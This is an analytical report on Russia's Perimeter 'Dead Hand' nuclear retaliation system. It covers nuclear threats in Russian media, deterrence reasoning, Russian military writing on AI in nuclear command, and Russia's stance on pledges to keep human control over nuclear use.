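Nuclear threats on Russian television often do not refer to Perimeter, the system known as the Dead Hand. On 27 February 2022, hours after Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto high alert, the state television host Dmitry Kiselyov said Russia's submarines could launch more than 500 warheads. He then asked, "Why do we need a world if Russia is not in it?" The passages quoted in The Moscow Times' *Why Do We Need a World if Russia Is Not In It?* (2022) threaten retaliation from submarines and do not mention the Dead Hand.

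News outlets also repeat old remarks as news. In March 2026, LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* gave the day and month of Medvedev's post but left out the year. The Greek site Gazzetta said he had issued the warning "recently". Both presented it alongside that spring's tensions, so a reader could easily count one post as two threats.

### Medvedev, Trump and the submarines

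Meduza's *‘A step towards war’* (2025) recounts the quarrel between Trump and Medvedev. On 28 July 2025 Trump told reporters that he was "not so interested" in talking to Putin any more and shortened his deadline for a ceasefire in Ukraine to 10 or 12 days. Medvedev replied on X that each new ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a Trump ally, told the Russians to get to the peace table, Medvedev called him "gramps" and told him to work on America first. Around midnight in Washington on 31 July, Trump wrote that India and Russia could take their "dead economies" down together. He also called Medvedev a failed former president who was "entering very dangerous territory".

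Medvedev answered on Telegram several hours later. He suggested that Trump recall his favourite films about "the walking dead" and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, and added a laughing emoji. Many English reports quote him as calling it the "fabled" Dead Hand. The Russian phrase is *nesushchestvuyushchaya v prirode*, which TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of ‘walking dead’* (2025) translated literally as "that doesn't exist in nature". Medvedev was punning on Trump's "dead economies". He nominally denied the existence of the system he was threatening Trump with, but anyone who knew of Perimeter would still have understood him.

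On 1 August Trump announced that he had "ordered two Nuclear Submarines to be positioned in the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's "foolish and inflammatory statements" were more than words, according to the post quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Trump again confirms US nuclear submarines near Russia after Medvedev threats*. The Moscow Times' *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* (2025) notes that Trump did not specify which of Medvedev's statements had provoked him, so the Dead Hand remark may not have been the main cause. He also did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The United States always keeps some nuclear-armed submarines on patrol, so the order may have changed very little. The Navy and the Pentagon would not comment on whether any submarine had moved, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines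 as Putin tight-lipped* (2025).

The Kremlin replied on 4 August, when Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for "the utmost restraint" in nuclear rhetoric. Asked by reporters about Trump's claim to be "totally prepared" for a nuclear standoff, he said nobody could win a nuclear war. *Kremlin Calls for Restraint After Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines* (The Moscow Times, 2025) noted that Putin himself had not commented publicly. *Kremlin spokesman says Russia is "very cautious" about nuclear weapons statements* (Mazurenko, 2025) cites Interfax quoting Peskov as saying that American submarines were always on combat duty anyway and that Moscow would rather not be drawn into such polemics. The day before Peskov spoke, Trump had announced that his envoy Steve Witkoff would go to Moscow that week, according to *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025).

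It is hard to judge how much weight Medvedev's words carry. He has no known role in ordering a nuclear launch. StratNews Global reported that critics of the Kremlin call him a loose cannon, but that some Western diplomats think his statements give some idea of senior policymakers' thinking. He probably knows more about nuclear command than most politicians because he was president from 2008 to 2012, when, by Khalin's chronology, the new control component for Object 1335 passed its tests. But writing the post required no more knowledge of Perimeter than a newspaper article would provide.

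### The commentators of September 2026

The remarks that followed the Kosvinsky investigation were mostly replies to foreign news coverage. On the afternoon of 28 September, Vesti carried comments that Kazakov had made to another Russian outlet. He belongs to the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, a Russian experts' association. He acknowledged that Russia had modernized Perimeter but called that "different news", because the system had always worked. Vesti's own background paragraph described Perimeter as a means of getting a retaliation order through.

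That evening the same outlet published Khodaryonok's much more threatening version. He said that Russia's likely adversary was constantly working out ways to strike, believing it could paralyse the leadership and so escape retaliation. "This will never happen," he told Vesti, because Perimeter would inflict unacceptable damage in any scenario. He was threatening retaliation and did not hint that Russia might use nuclear weapons first.

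Life.ru went furthest, presenting Perimeter as a machine that needs no person in the decision chain. It claimed that a late-1990s computer could order retaliation within 45 seconds of finishing its checks, and that, "according to available data", a neural network now does this faster. But in the same article, retired colonel Anatoly Matviychuk said that people control the situation until the system stops getting answers from them. The article relies heavily on old quotations, including Yesin's from 2018, and offers no evidence for the neural network.

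The 20-minute timer in Krapivnik's claim resembles the countdown that Perimeter's designers abandoned. Krapivnik, a former American officer, made the claim to the Russian outlet TST and gave no indication of how he would know. The Vietnamese site Soha brought it to a wider audience in its article *TST*.

None of these speakers was an official, and their employers and hosts had an interest in making the system sound formidable. State outlets published some of their remarks, which suggests the authorities did not mind the message.

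### Threats made since then

The most serious threat later that autumn again came from Medvedev, who did not mention the Dead Hand this time. In an article for the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, published on 23 November 2026, he argued that Russian policy in effect permits a preventive nuclear strike if massed non-nuclear attacks threaten the state's existence or cause it unacceptable damage. Vesti quoted the passage. According to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg (2026), he also wrote that Putin alone would make the final decision, weighing the circumstances and keeping the response in proportion to the damage. Medvedev had made similar threats before. According to the Ukrainian site Glavred (2026), he threatened a preventive strike in May 2023 and told the United States in April 2026 that warheads were aimed at it.

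A threat of this kind depends on an opponent believing that a person would choose nuclear war after deliberating, whereas a Dead Hand is frightening because nobody is left to choose. The same week, Peskov called Russia's nuclear forces a reliable guarantee of its security in a "very, very hostile environment", and the American envoy Jared Kushner reported that Putin had assured Washington he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Neither statement, as reported in UNN's *The Kremlin has once again started talking about nuclear weapons* (2026), mentions Perimeter.

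### Why a machine might make a threat credible

A threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to make credible, because retaliating cannot restore a country that has already been destroyed, and the surviving leaders or officers might decide against it. An enemy who expects them to hesitate may be tempted to strike. If a machine that nobody can stop controls the response, the enemy can no longer count on hesitation, because the state has already committed itself to retaliating.

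The American strategist Herman Kahn took this reasoning to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine that could destroy all human life, with a computer that would set it off when sensors detected a certain number of nuclear explosions on American soil. Kahn did not recommend building it because, although the threat would be frightening and credible, nobody could control the machine and a single failure would kill everyone.

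In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has a doomsday machine. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the title character, who calls the machine convincing because its automatic process "rules out human meddling". Life.ru makes nearly the same argument in earnest, claiming that Perimeter is invulnerable to attempts to "negotiate" because an opponent can influence people but not a machine.

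Schwartz and Horowitz, American political scientists, tested whether automation would also help a state that uses nuclear threats for aggression. They surveyed more than 100 members of the British parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Randomly chosen respondents read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while the others read about a threat under normal human control. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. The parliamentarians were nine points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

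The result for the public is probably real, but the result for the parliamentarians is less certain. If about 100 of them were divided evenly between the two versions, the standard error of the difference would be around 10 points, so chance could easily produce a nine-point gap. Respondents were also told that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its opponents of that. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that it could hardly do so by sharing the system's source code.

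They suggest that leaders could gain credibility by publicly declaring that a system exists and is switched on, since they would lose face if the claim proved false. Medvedev declared neither. He also invoked the Dead Hand in a dispute over a ceasefire deadline and sanctions, where it makes little sense as a commitment because, by every informed account, Perimeter is for retaliating after nuclear explosions, not for responding to tariffs.

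### A deterrent that nobody announced

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if it is kept secret. The Soviet Union did keep Perimeter secret. According to a 1993 *New York Times* report summarized by RBC, American intelligence first noticed the system in November 1984, when it detected test launches of two missiles 40 minutes apart. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson described Perimeter to former CIA director James Woolsey in 2009, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." ABC News reported that Yarynich was still worried that talking about the system put him at risk.

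A simple calculation shows how much secrecy can weaken deterrence. Suppose an adversary expects retaliation with probability *h* if people decide and *a* if a machine decides, and believes with probability *b* that the machine exists. The adversary's overall estimate of the probability of retaliation is then *ba* + (1 − *b*)*h*. The table uses 60 percent for *h* and 95 percent for *a*, figures chosen only for illustration.

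| Situation | *b* | Expected chance of retaliation | Risk of an accidental launch by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real machine, kept secret | 0 | 60% | Yes |
| Real machine, partly believed | 20% | 67% | Yes |
| Bluff, partly believed | 20% | 67% | No |
| Real machine, fully believed | 100% | 95% | Yes |

A secret machine can malfunction like any other but does nothing to deter an attack. A bluff deters as well as a real machine if opponents believe in both equally, and it avoids the risk of malfunction. A government that wanted only to frighten its enemies would therefore do best to spread rumours of automation and keep people in charge, which is one reason to distrust boasts about automation. The added deterrence may be small in any case, since few governments would accept even a 60 percent chance of losing their cities.

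The 1985 proposal to tell the adversary about Perimeter would have ended the secrecy, but by all indications the leadership never adopted it. Perhaps it kept the secret out of habit, despite the strategic case for disclosure, or the General Staff feared that publicity would help the Americans find the command posts and jam the signals. A simpler explanation is that Perimeter was not mainly meant to frighten the United States.

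### The argument that Perimeter calms a crisis

On this view, the people who needed to know about the system were the Soviet leaders. Yarynich made this argument to Thompson for his 2009 *Wired* article, and Pifer makes it too. They argue that a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his death can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real.

The effect can be large. If, for simplicity, a leader considers failing to retaliate against a real attack as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, and retaliation will still follow a real attack with probability *r* if he waits, he will prefer to launch only when his confidence in the warning exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). That threshold is 67 percent when *r* is 50 percent and 91 percent when *r* is 90 percent. The effect doesn't require the adversary to know about the system, so this explanation fits the secrecy much better than the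 commitment theory does. It also fits Podvig's account of a command system built to retaliate after riding out an attack.

The best evidence against this view is Yesin's 2018 argument for pre-emption, which he made while believing that Perimeter worked. Confidence that an order will get through helps little if hardly any missiles are left to receive it. The calming effect also does not require automation, because a staffed post that survives gives the leader nearly the same assurance.

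Russian media sometimes make the broader claim that Perimeter supports global stability. NSN (2026), a Russian news service, cited unnamed military experts who called it a key factor because it makes an attack on Russia unthinkable. This is ordinary deterrence, which any force able to survive a first strike would provide.

### What the threats reveal, and the forces' readiness

Medvedev, Khodaryonok and Life.ru all want foreign readers to believe that killing Russia's leaders would not save an attacker. Their remarks are good evidence of that aim but weak evidence of how the equipment works, because each could have used the same words whether an officer or a circuit gives the final order. The difference between Kazakov's modest claim and Life.ru's claim about a neural network suggests that nobody had told them all to say the same thing about automation.

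A threat deserves more attention if nuclear forces change their posture at the same time. None of the accounts of the July 2025 quarrel reports such a change in Russia. The only announced movement was American, and the Pentagon did not confirm it. The comments of September 2026 followed years of building work, but the reports do not connect them with any new alert. Only Kiselyov's broadcast came with an alert order, which Putin had given before Kiselyov went on air. The order is evidence of what Putin wanted, but it does not establish what the forces then did.

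Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing if unusual numbers of launchers or submarines left their bases. They might not notice if the leadership sent a preliminary command or selected an automatic mode, since either could happen inside the command network without moving any missiles. The lack of visible preparations is therefore a good reason to doubt that Medvedev's post signalled a coming attack, but it is weak evidence of which mode Russia's command posts were in that week.

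## Russian military journals on artificial intelligence in the strategic forces

Russian officers and military scientists write about artificial intelligence mainly in *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the Defence Ministry's journal of military theory. They describe it far more modestly than Life.ru, which claimed that a neural network already orders retaliation. Most of their proposals for the nuclear forces would help people assess a warning, plan a strike or keep ageing missiles working. The proposals generally leave the launch decision to people, though some of the writers' arguments could also support automating it.

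Oleg Shakirov's 2023 survey for the European Leadership Network covers the nuclear part of this literature. Shakirov relied mainly on military journals for early warning and command, and on international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. He found that the two groups of authors overlap only occasionally. Officers mostly discuss how to make equipment work, so an article that ignores the risk of accidental war may reflect its author's profession more than his opinion. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (2025), Puranen and Kukkola of Finland's National Defence University studied Russian military publications from January 2014 to October 2024, looking for shared assumptions about AI in both conventional and nuclear warfare.

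### What Russian authors call artificial intelligence

The Strategic Missile Forces' online encyclopaedia defines military AI as research into models, systems and devices that imitate human perception and reasoning. According to Stefanovich's article for the Russian International Affairs Council, the encyclopaedia lists three applications for the missile forces: decision support, intelligent weapons (mainly missile guidance) and expert systems. An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge and applies it to new cases.

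Burenok, the head of the Defence Ministry's leading institute for military AI, defines AI more strictly. Puranen and Kukkola report that he considers intuition, adaptability and self-learning the marks of AI. Even Russia's most advanced automated command systems do not meet that standard, because they are expert systems that follow predefined rules and do not learn. Work on such systems began in the 1950s alongside the Soviet missile programme, according to Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*.

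In an article written around 2019, Stefanovich claimed that "elements of AI" already support decisions about the strategic nuclear forces, but he did not identify a system in service that does this. By the encyclopaedia's definition of AI, a rule-based program from the 1980s would be enough to make his claim true, so it is poor evidence that Russia uses machine learning in nuclear command.

### The proposals by function

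The table sorts the proposals by the job the software would do. The entries on robots come from writing about the armed forces in general.

| Function | What authors propose | What they report as existing | Who keeps the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing warning data | Estimate an attack's scale, source and possible purpose | Automatic detection and tracking | Duty personnel judge whether a launch is genuine |
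| Decision support | Merge data from many sources and prepare options | Automated command systems and "elements of AI" | Commanders |
| Planning and retargeting | Move forces out of danger and redistribute warheads among targets | Automated retargeting in the missile forces' network | The leadership orders the strike, but software may shape the target list |
| Missile guidance against defences | On-board guidance, "smart" decoys and random changes of course | AI in missile guidance, described as a present reality | People order the launch, and the missile's software controls its flight |
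| Guarding mobile launchers | Robots for reconnaissance, combat and support | No specific system for nuclear launchers | Unclear, because the proposed robots range from partly to fully autonomous |

### Processing warning data

Stefanovich says the main tasks for AI in early warning are threat assessment and damage prediction. The software would help staff understand how large an attack is, where it came from and what the enemy may intend, and then prepare a response quickly.

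Sensors can measure the number and origin of missiles, but not intent. To infer intent, software would need a model of how an enemy behaves. Because no country has ever attacked Russia with nuclear missiles, developers would have to train a learning system on simulations, exercises and test launches, so its judgement of a real attack would depend on their assumptions about one.

Even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. If the sensors register 100 ambiguous events a year and the software wrongly classifies one in a thousand as an attack, it will raise one false alarm every ten years on average. If a real attack happens once in a thousand years and the software never misses one, only about one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. These numbers are invented, but they show why staff need other evidence before they believe an alarm.

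In the official account of the March 2022 North Korean launch that Shakirov's survey quotes, the warning service's staff made that final check themselves.

### The Don-2N radar

The Don-2N radar at Sofrino, near Moscow, is an example of a system in which machines do most of the work but people keep the permission to fire. It guides the missile defence system around the capital, whose interceptors are generally thought to carry nuclear warheads. An engagement has four steps:

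1. The radar automatically detects and tracks incoming warheads.
2. The system sends target data to the interceptor launchers.
3. It offers the crew options for action.
4. The crew releases the interceptors.

The available time limits how much a person can decide. A warhead travelling at 7 kilometres a second covers 1,500 kilometres in about three and a half minutes. If radar first detected it at that distance and an officer took 30 seconds to approve each interception, he could approve seven before the first warhead landed. Against a larger attack, the crew would have to approve the whole engagement with a single decision and let the software choose which interceptor to fire at each warhead.

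The case for automation is much stronger here than for retaliation. An interceptor that launches a minute late is useless, but a country that has survived an attack can retaliate hours later. Retaliation also requires one decision rather than dozens. And starting a nuclear war by mistake is worse than wasting interceptors, even nuclear ones. The radar therefore illustrates how Russian engineers divide work between people and machines, but it is a poor precedent for launching intercontinental missiles automatically.

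### Decision support for commanders

In articles on decision support, military authors quoted by Shakirov write that commanders need large amounts of varied and contradictory data. They add that the growing pace of war makes it more urgent to improve commanders' decisions "using the available automated systems", meaning equipment the forces already have.

Other authors are more ambitious about AI. Puranen and Kukkola found Russian military scholars who claim that it can make decisions in war with incomplete information, amid uncertainty and rapid change. This claim is hard to assess for nuclear war because there are no past nuclear exchanges to compare a program's recommendations with. One proposal is a "Unified Information Space" that would use AI to give commanders more reliable information in closer to real time. At the strategic level, authors suggest using AI to identify and forecast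 threats.

In public statements, officials mostly give AI a supporting role. According to CNAS (2024), a US research organization, the Defence Ministry plans to use AI to analyse data and help commanders and operators make decisions, but CNAS also expects Russia to use AI in nuclear command.

Stefanovich warns that an enemy could interfere with decision-support software or the systems that carry data to it. An intruder might do damage without launch codes by altering what commanders see. The infrastructure clause in the Basic Principles would cover an intrusion that stopped Russia from retaliating, but not one that made Russia's leaders see an attack that was not happening.

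### Planning and retargeting

Stefanovich expects machine learning to help commanders move forces away from incoming attacks and optimize their plans for retaliation. He sees targeting as the most promising use of AI in weapons. Image-processing software could recognize a target's type, exact location and vulnerable parts, and help distribute warheads among targets.

A simplified example shows what retargeting could gain. Suppose that Russia has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Each missile has a 15 percent chance of surviving a first strike, which is the expected survival rate for mobile launchers in one Soviet document. Every surviving missile hits its target. If staff fix the targets before the war, assigning *n* missiles to a target gives a probability of 1 − 0.85ⁿ that at least one survives to hit it. Reaching 90 percent takes 15 missiles, so the force can cover only six targets.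 About 15 missiles will survive the attack, and if staff can retarget them afterward, each can hit a different target.

The calculation is easy and does not require AI. Finding out which launchers have survived and sending them new instructions is harder, and depends mainly on communications. Machine learning might help estimate the damage from partial reports, but better radios could help more.

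The president would still decide whether to retaliate, but he might approve a target list that software had just revised. Officers at a reserve post could have even less opportunity to check the list. Planners could limit the software's changes by ranking the targets in advance and excluding some entirely, so people would make the important choices before the war. The proposals that Stefanovich describes leave open how much of the target selection software should do.

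### Missile guidance and nuclear drones

Software on board a missile takes over after people have ordered the launch. Stefanovich points to Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle launched on an intercontinental missile. He thinks it needs its own intelligent guidance system because guiding it externally in flight is extremely difficult. He also mentions decoys that respond to defences, and random changes of course that would make a warhead harder to intercept.

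Russian missiles have long had autonomous guidance. The P-700 Granit, an anti-ship cruise missile that entered service in 1983, had what a Russian press account calls AI algorithms in its on-board computer. A ballistic missile needs no further orders after launch, so making it better at evading interceptors takes no decision away from people. Better evasion may also reduce the pressure to launch early, because a country needs fewer missiles left after an attack if it trusts them to get through.

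A human launch order is a weaker safeguard for Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, because the drone is much slower. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take more than two days to travel 5,000 kilometres. A war could end in that time, and it is difficult to send orders to a vehicle deep underwater. Stefanovich sees uses for AI in Poseidon but considers it very dangerous if the drone gets out of control or meets an adversary's drones.

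### Protecting and maintaining mobile launchers

Mobile launchers need protection from saboteurs and drones when they leave their bases. Shakirov notes a concern in Russian writing that an enemy could use AI-enabled drones against nuclear forces or their command infrastructure. This concern gives the missile forces a reason to want better sensors and faster defences around their launchers. Russian authors writing about the armed forces in general propose robots for reconnaissance, combat and support. Puranen and Kukkola report that these authors expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop.

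A guard robot would not need a connection to the launch system. But if it mistakenly fired on Russian troops or civilians during a crisis, officers could take the shooting for the start of an attack.

The research on supply and maintenance is more concrete. Stefanovich cites a 2015 article in which Isayev and three colleagues propose an automated logistics system for mobile missile units. They estimated that it would reduce how much information the units had to transmit and make their communications more stable under jamming. Less radio traffic could also make the launchers harder to find.

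A 2018 conference paper by Gaivoronsky and colleagues describes a neural network that predicts how much longer the components of a missile system will last. The missile forces could use such a tool, since they have repeatedly extended the service lives of old missiles. The researchers tested it in a full-scale experiment on civilian air conditioners. The test showed that the method could work on real machinery, but the method was still far from being in service with the missile forces.

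Such supporting software can affect nuclear decisions indirectly. If it overestimated how long a component would last, commanders might count on missiles that would fail. If it underestimated that time, they might think their force was weaker than it was and feel more pressure to launch early. Shakirov recommends that governments study how far AI in supporting systems could affect the functions that nuclear command depends on.

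### The argument for keeping people in the loop

According to a second-hand English summary of Shakirov's report, Igor Fazletdinov, an officer of the Strategic Missile Forces, and others argue that no level of artificial intelligence should remove people from the control loop. Their objection would therefore still apply if the software improved. Without the full argument, it is hard to know which decisions they want people to make. Being in the loop could mean approving every launch, or supervising equipment that would launch without human approval.

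Karakaev calls the system for delivering orders "automated" rather than "automatic" and rejects the idea that AI will end human duty shifts. Keeping officers on duty would still leave open whether humans make the decisions, because those officers need not be the ones who decide. Karakaev commands them, so he has an institutional reason to defend their role, whatever he thinks of the technology.

Some civilian scholars in Russia argue that people should stay involved because users often cannot follow how an AI system reaches its conclusion, so they cannot properly check it and should not trust it automatically. On this view, an officer needs both the right to refuse and enough time and information to know when refusing would be justified. Puranen and Kukkola report that Russian military scholars have been pointing out ethical risks of using AI in combat since the early 2020s, although they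 usually still consider its military use essential.

Tradition may also help preserve the human role. Riddle calls the Russian approach to military AI conservative, meaning that the military tries to modernize with limited resources while preserving the existing order. A centralized command would probably be reluctant to give software authority it denies most of its generals. But the same preference for central control could make a machine attractive to leaders who doubt that their officers would carry out an order to retaliate.

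### Arguments for a faster or more automatic response

Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* reports that some Russian military writers expect the growing use of AI to turn people mainly into monitors. They would watch the combat environment, analyse the decisions of robotic systems and monitor "the issuance of attack commands". This forecast concerns the armed forces in general, not nuclear launches. The paper also reports that the military establishment currently expects people to remain in the loop and make the decisions.

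If this forecast came true in nuclear command, an officer could no longer prevent a launch by withholding approval. The officer would only monitor the system and would have to intervene to stop a launch. Monitoring is therefore a much weaker form of control than approval, and Perimeter's designers abandoned their countdown because of the same weakness.

The argument about speed is more common. According to another article for the Russian International Affairs Council, the main drawback of people compared with machines is the time they need to assess a situation and decide. But the article presents the shrinking time for strategic decisions as a threat to stability, citing American programmes such as the Pentagon's Maven as examples, and does not recommend that Russia hand its own decisions to machines. Still, a reader who accepts that people are too slow could easily conclude that Russia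 needs a faster system too.

Puranen and Kukkola also found authors in the journals who believe that AI could make decapitation and disarming strikes realistic by improving an enemy's ability to find and hit critical targets. That would threaten the basis of nuclear deterrence. This belief can serve as a premise for automation, but additional reserve posts would be another possible response.

Rogozin, the former space agency chief, was deputy prime minister in 2016 when he told an audience at Tomsk Polytechnic University that he feared "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine". According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike* (2016), he also predicted that hypersonic warheads would soon change Russia's security from nuclear attack. His remark shows that a senior official considered machine retaliation realistic enough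 to warn against it. It also suggests that he did not think Russia had already given a machine this right, though he may not have known every detail of nuclear command.

### Stefanovich on fully automatic retaliation

Stefanovich writes that automatic retaliation is "technologically feasible" and that giving machines authority in advance "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates rapidly. He says launch orders could in theory be issued and executed autonomously through Perimeter, but thinks it may be more accurate to regard Perimeter and its command missiles as another channel of nuclear command. He does not recommend automating retaliation.

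Stefanovich's claim about feasibility is easy to accept, because even the Soviet proposal of 1985 did not need advanced AI. Making such a system reliable enough to trust is harder, and he does not claim that anyone has done it.

The forecast depends on political conditions, some of which have worsened since 2019. Stefanovich (2025) argues that the collapse of arms control has made technology crucial to strategic stability, and looks for ways to reduce technology's destabilizing effects. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. By his reasoning, the idea of automatic retaliation is more likely to come up now than in 2019. This does not mean that Russia's leaders have discussed it or would adopt it. Stefanovich is a civilian researcher, and neither article gives evidence of a decision inside the Defence Ministry.

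### Professional debate and adopted policy

An article in *Voennaya Mysl* is good evidence of what its author thinks and which problems the military considers worth studying, but weaker evidence of policy. Puranen and Kukkola caution that these debates do not entirely match how the armed forces and the ministry prepare for war. While some authors imagined future wars won largely through information technology, the military kept developing weapons for limited wars and nuclear deterrence. The invasion of Ukraine then turned attention back to winning a large conventional war.

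The details of Russian nuclear command are state secrets, so an officer who knew of a working AI system in a command post could not describe it in an open journal. A detailed article is more likely to describe an idea or a laboratory model than equipment in use, and the lack of articles about automatic launch does not show that nobody is working on it. Since 2022, Russian law has also punished "discrediting" the armed forces, which gives authors another reason to avoid writing about systems that failed.

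Authors can also gain from making big promises about AI. In 2021 Russia made AI a priority of its state armaments programme for 2027–2033, and in 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for using it in the armed forces. A research institute may therefore find it easier to get money if it presents its work as AI. Puranen and Kukkola cite claims that AI could make weapons 5 to 15 times more effective, but such figures mean little unless the authors explain what they measured.

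Burenok concludes, in a passage quoted by Shakirov, that AI is becoming one of the main areas of scientific and technological progress. As president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, he has the expertise to judge this, but he also heads a Defence Ministry institute that works on military AI, which may benefit if the ministry agrees with him. His complaint that others call simple algorithms AI is more credible because it goes against that interest.

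The military's digital projects also show that a proposal can be far from working equipment. Russia has written detailed technical standards for its command systems and is moving those systems to Astra Linux, a domestically controlled operating system. CSIS finds that these steps have not by themselves overcome the institutional problems that prevent the systems from working together. In 2025 the military began systematically collecting data on drone operations and strike results to develop tactical AI software. Those data could help software recognize a vehicle or choose a drone's route, but almost none of them would help it distinguish a nuclear attack from a false alarm.

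## Russia's diplomatic record on human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain, France and China have each made some version of a public pledge that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia, the only other nuclear-weapon state recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had not done so by the end of 2025, when it also voted against a United Nations resolution calling for such commitments. A pledge of this kind commits a government, at least politically, unlike the arguments Russian officers can make in their journals for keeping people in the control loop.

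### What the other four have pledged

The United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They made the pledge in a working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in August 2022, and called it long-standing policy. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the resolution that Russia opposed, contains the same words but attributes them only to France and Britain.

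The resolution mentions the United States for a different statement, made with China. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first public commitment on the subject alongside another nuclear power.

The American-Chinese formula covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 formula also covers the steps before it, such as assessing a warning, and the steps after it, such as sending the launch order. The General Assembly uses a third formula, demanding human "control and oversight" over the whole command system and urging nuclear-weapon states to declare that systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

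The table applies the three formulas to arrangements that Russia has used or considered. The answers are interpretations, because none of the governments has explained how its words would apply to these arrangements.

| Arrangement | United States and China, 2024 | United States, Britain and France, 2022 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software grades an alarm and sends it to the leaders, and no officer checks it | Allowed, if the leaders still decide | Not allowed, if the grading is critical to the decision | Allowed only with some human oversight |
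| A silo missile launches on a command missile's signal, with no action by its crew | Allowed, because people have already decided | Unclear, because a person ordered the launch but nobody at the silo took part | Probably allowed |
| Leaders switch on automatic retaliation in a crisis, and it launches after their deaths | Arguable, because they decided in advance | Not allowed on an ordinary reading | Probably not allowed |

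The second arrangement is how Perimeter delivers orders, according to its veterans. The third is the Soviet proposal of 1985. A government could therefore adopt the American-Chinese formula and keep Perimeter as they describe it. It could even argue that the 1985 proposal complied, although most people would think such a system defeated the pledge's purpose.

All the pledges leave room for interpretation. In the 2022 formula, each government judges for itself which actions are "critical". The verb "maintain" also implies that human control already exists, so the pledges are partly claims about present practice that outsiders cannot check. None of them is a treaty or provides for inspection.

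### Talks among the five, and the summits on military AI

Russia takes part in regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon states, usually called the P5 process. On 3 January 2022, seven weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, the leaders of the five declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also said that each intended to strengthen its national measures against unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A rule that a person must approve every launch would be one such measure, but the declaration did not mention such a rule or AI.

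In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the 2022 pledge on human control. Russia was then coordinating talks among the five recognized nuclear powers, a role it passed to China that summer, and the five issued no joint text on human control during its term. China and the United States made a joint statement on the subject in November. Three days later Moscow issued a new edition of the Basic Principles, which reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president but contains no commitment on automation. Putin had previewed the changes in September, so the omission was probably not a reply to Biden and Xi.

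Russian experts have been more willing than Russian diplomats to discuss the subject. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023) describes a European Leadership Network project that brought together specialists from all five countries in confidential meetings. The organizers commissioned a survey of the debate in each of four countries, including Russia, and held two workshops. In the second, participants used tabletop exercises to work through crises in which one side believed its adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system.

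Saltini concluded that all five states emphasize human oversight of nuclear decisions and agree with keeping "humans-in-the-loop", though she found it unclear how far they mean the same thing. Her finding is evidence of what Russian specialists and officials tend to say, but it does not bind Russia to the principle. The participants were analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from industry, and the US State Department funded the project. Saltini recommended that governments discuss human control in official bilateral talks, which would have been unnecessary if they had already agreed on it.

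Russia has been absent from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). SIPRI lists these summits, along with the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as the places where governments have increasingly discussed military AI since 2023. The second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, is the most relevant to nuclear weapons because its closing document repeated the 2022 formula on human control almost word for word. China attended but did not endorse the document.

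The Dutch government did not invite Russia to the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, because of the war in Ukraine, so Russia's absence should not be counted as a refusal. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025), Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior Russian arms control diplomat, accused the summits' organizers of settling standards "behind closed doors" and then asking everyone else to approve them. He exaggerated in claiming that the overwhelming majority of UN members did not take part, since more than 90 of the 193 members sent representatives to Seoul, but he was right that major developers of such weapons, including Russia, were missing.

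### Russia's votes in the General Assembly

Russia has voted against every General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, military AI or AI in nuclear command since the first in 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again in December. The table gives the full Assembly's votes. The 2025 totals come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the committee.

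| Subject and year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Military AI, 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

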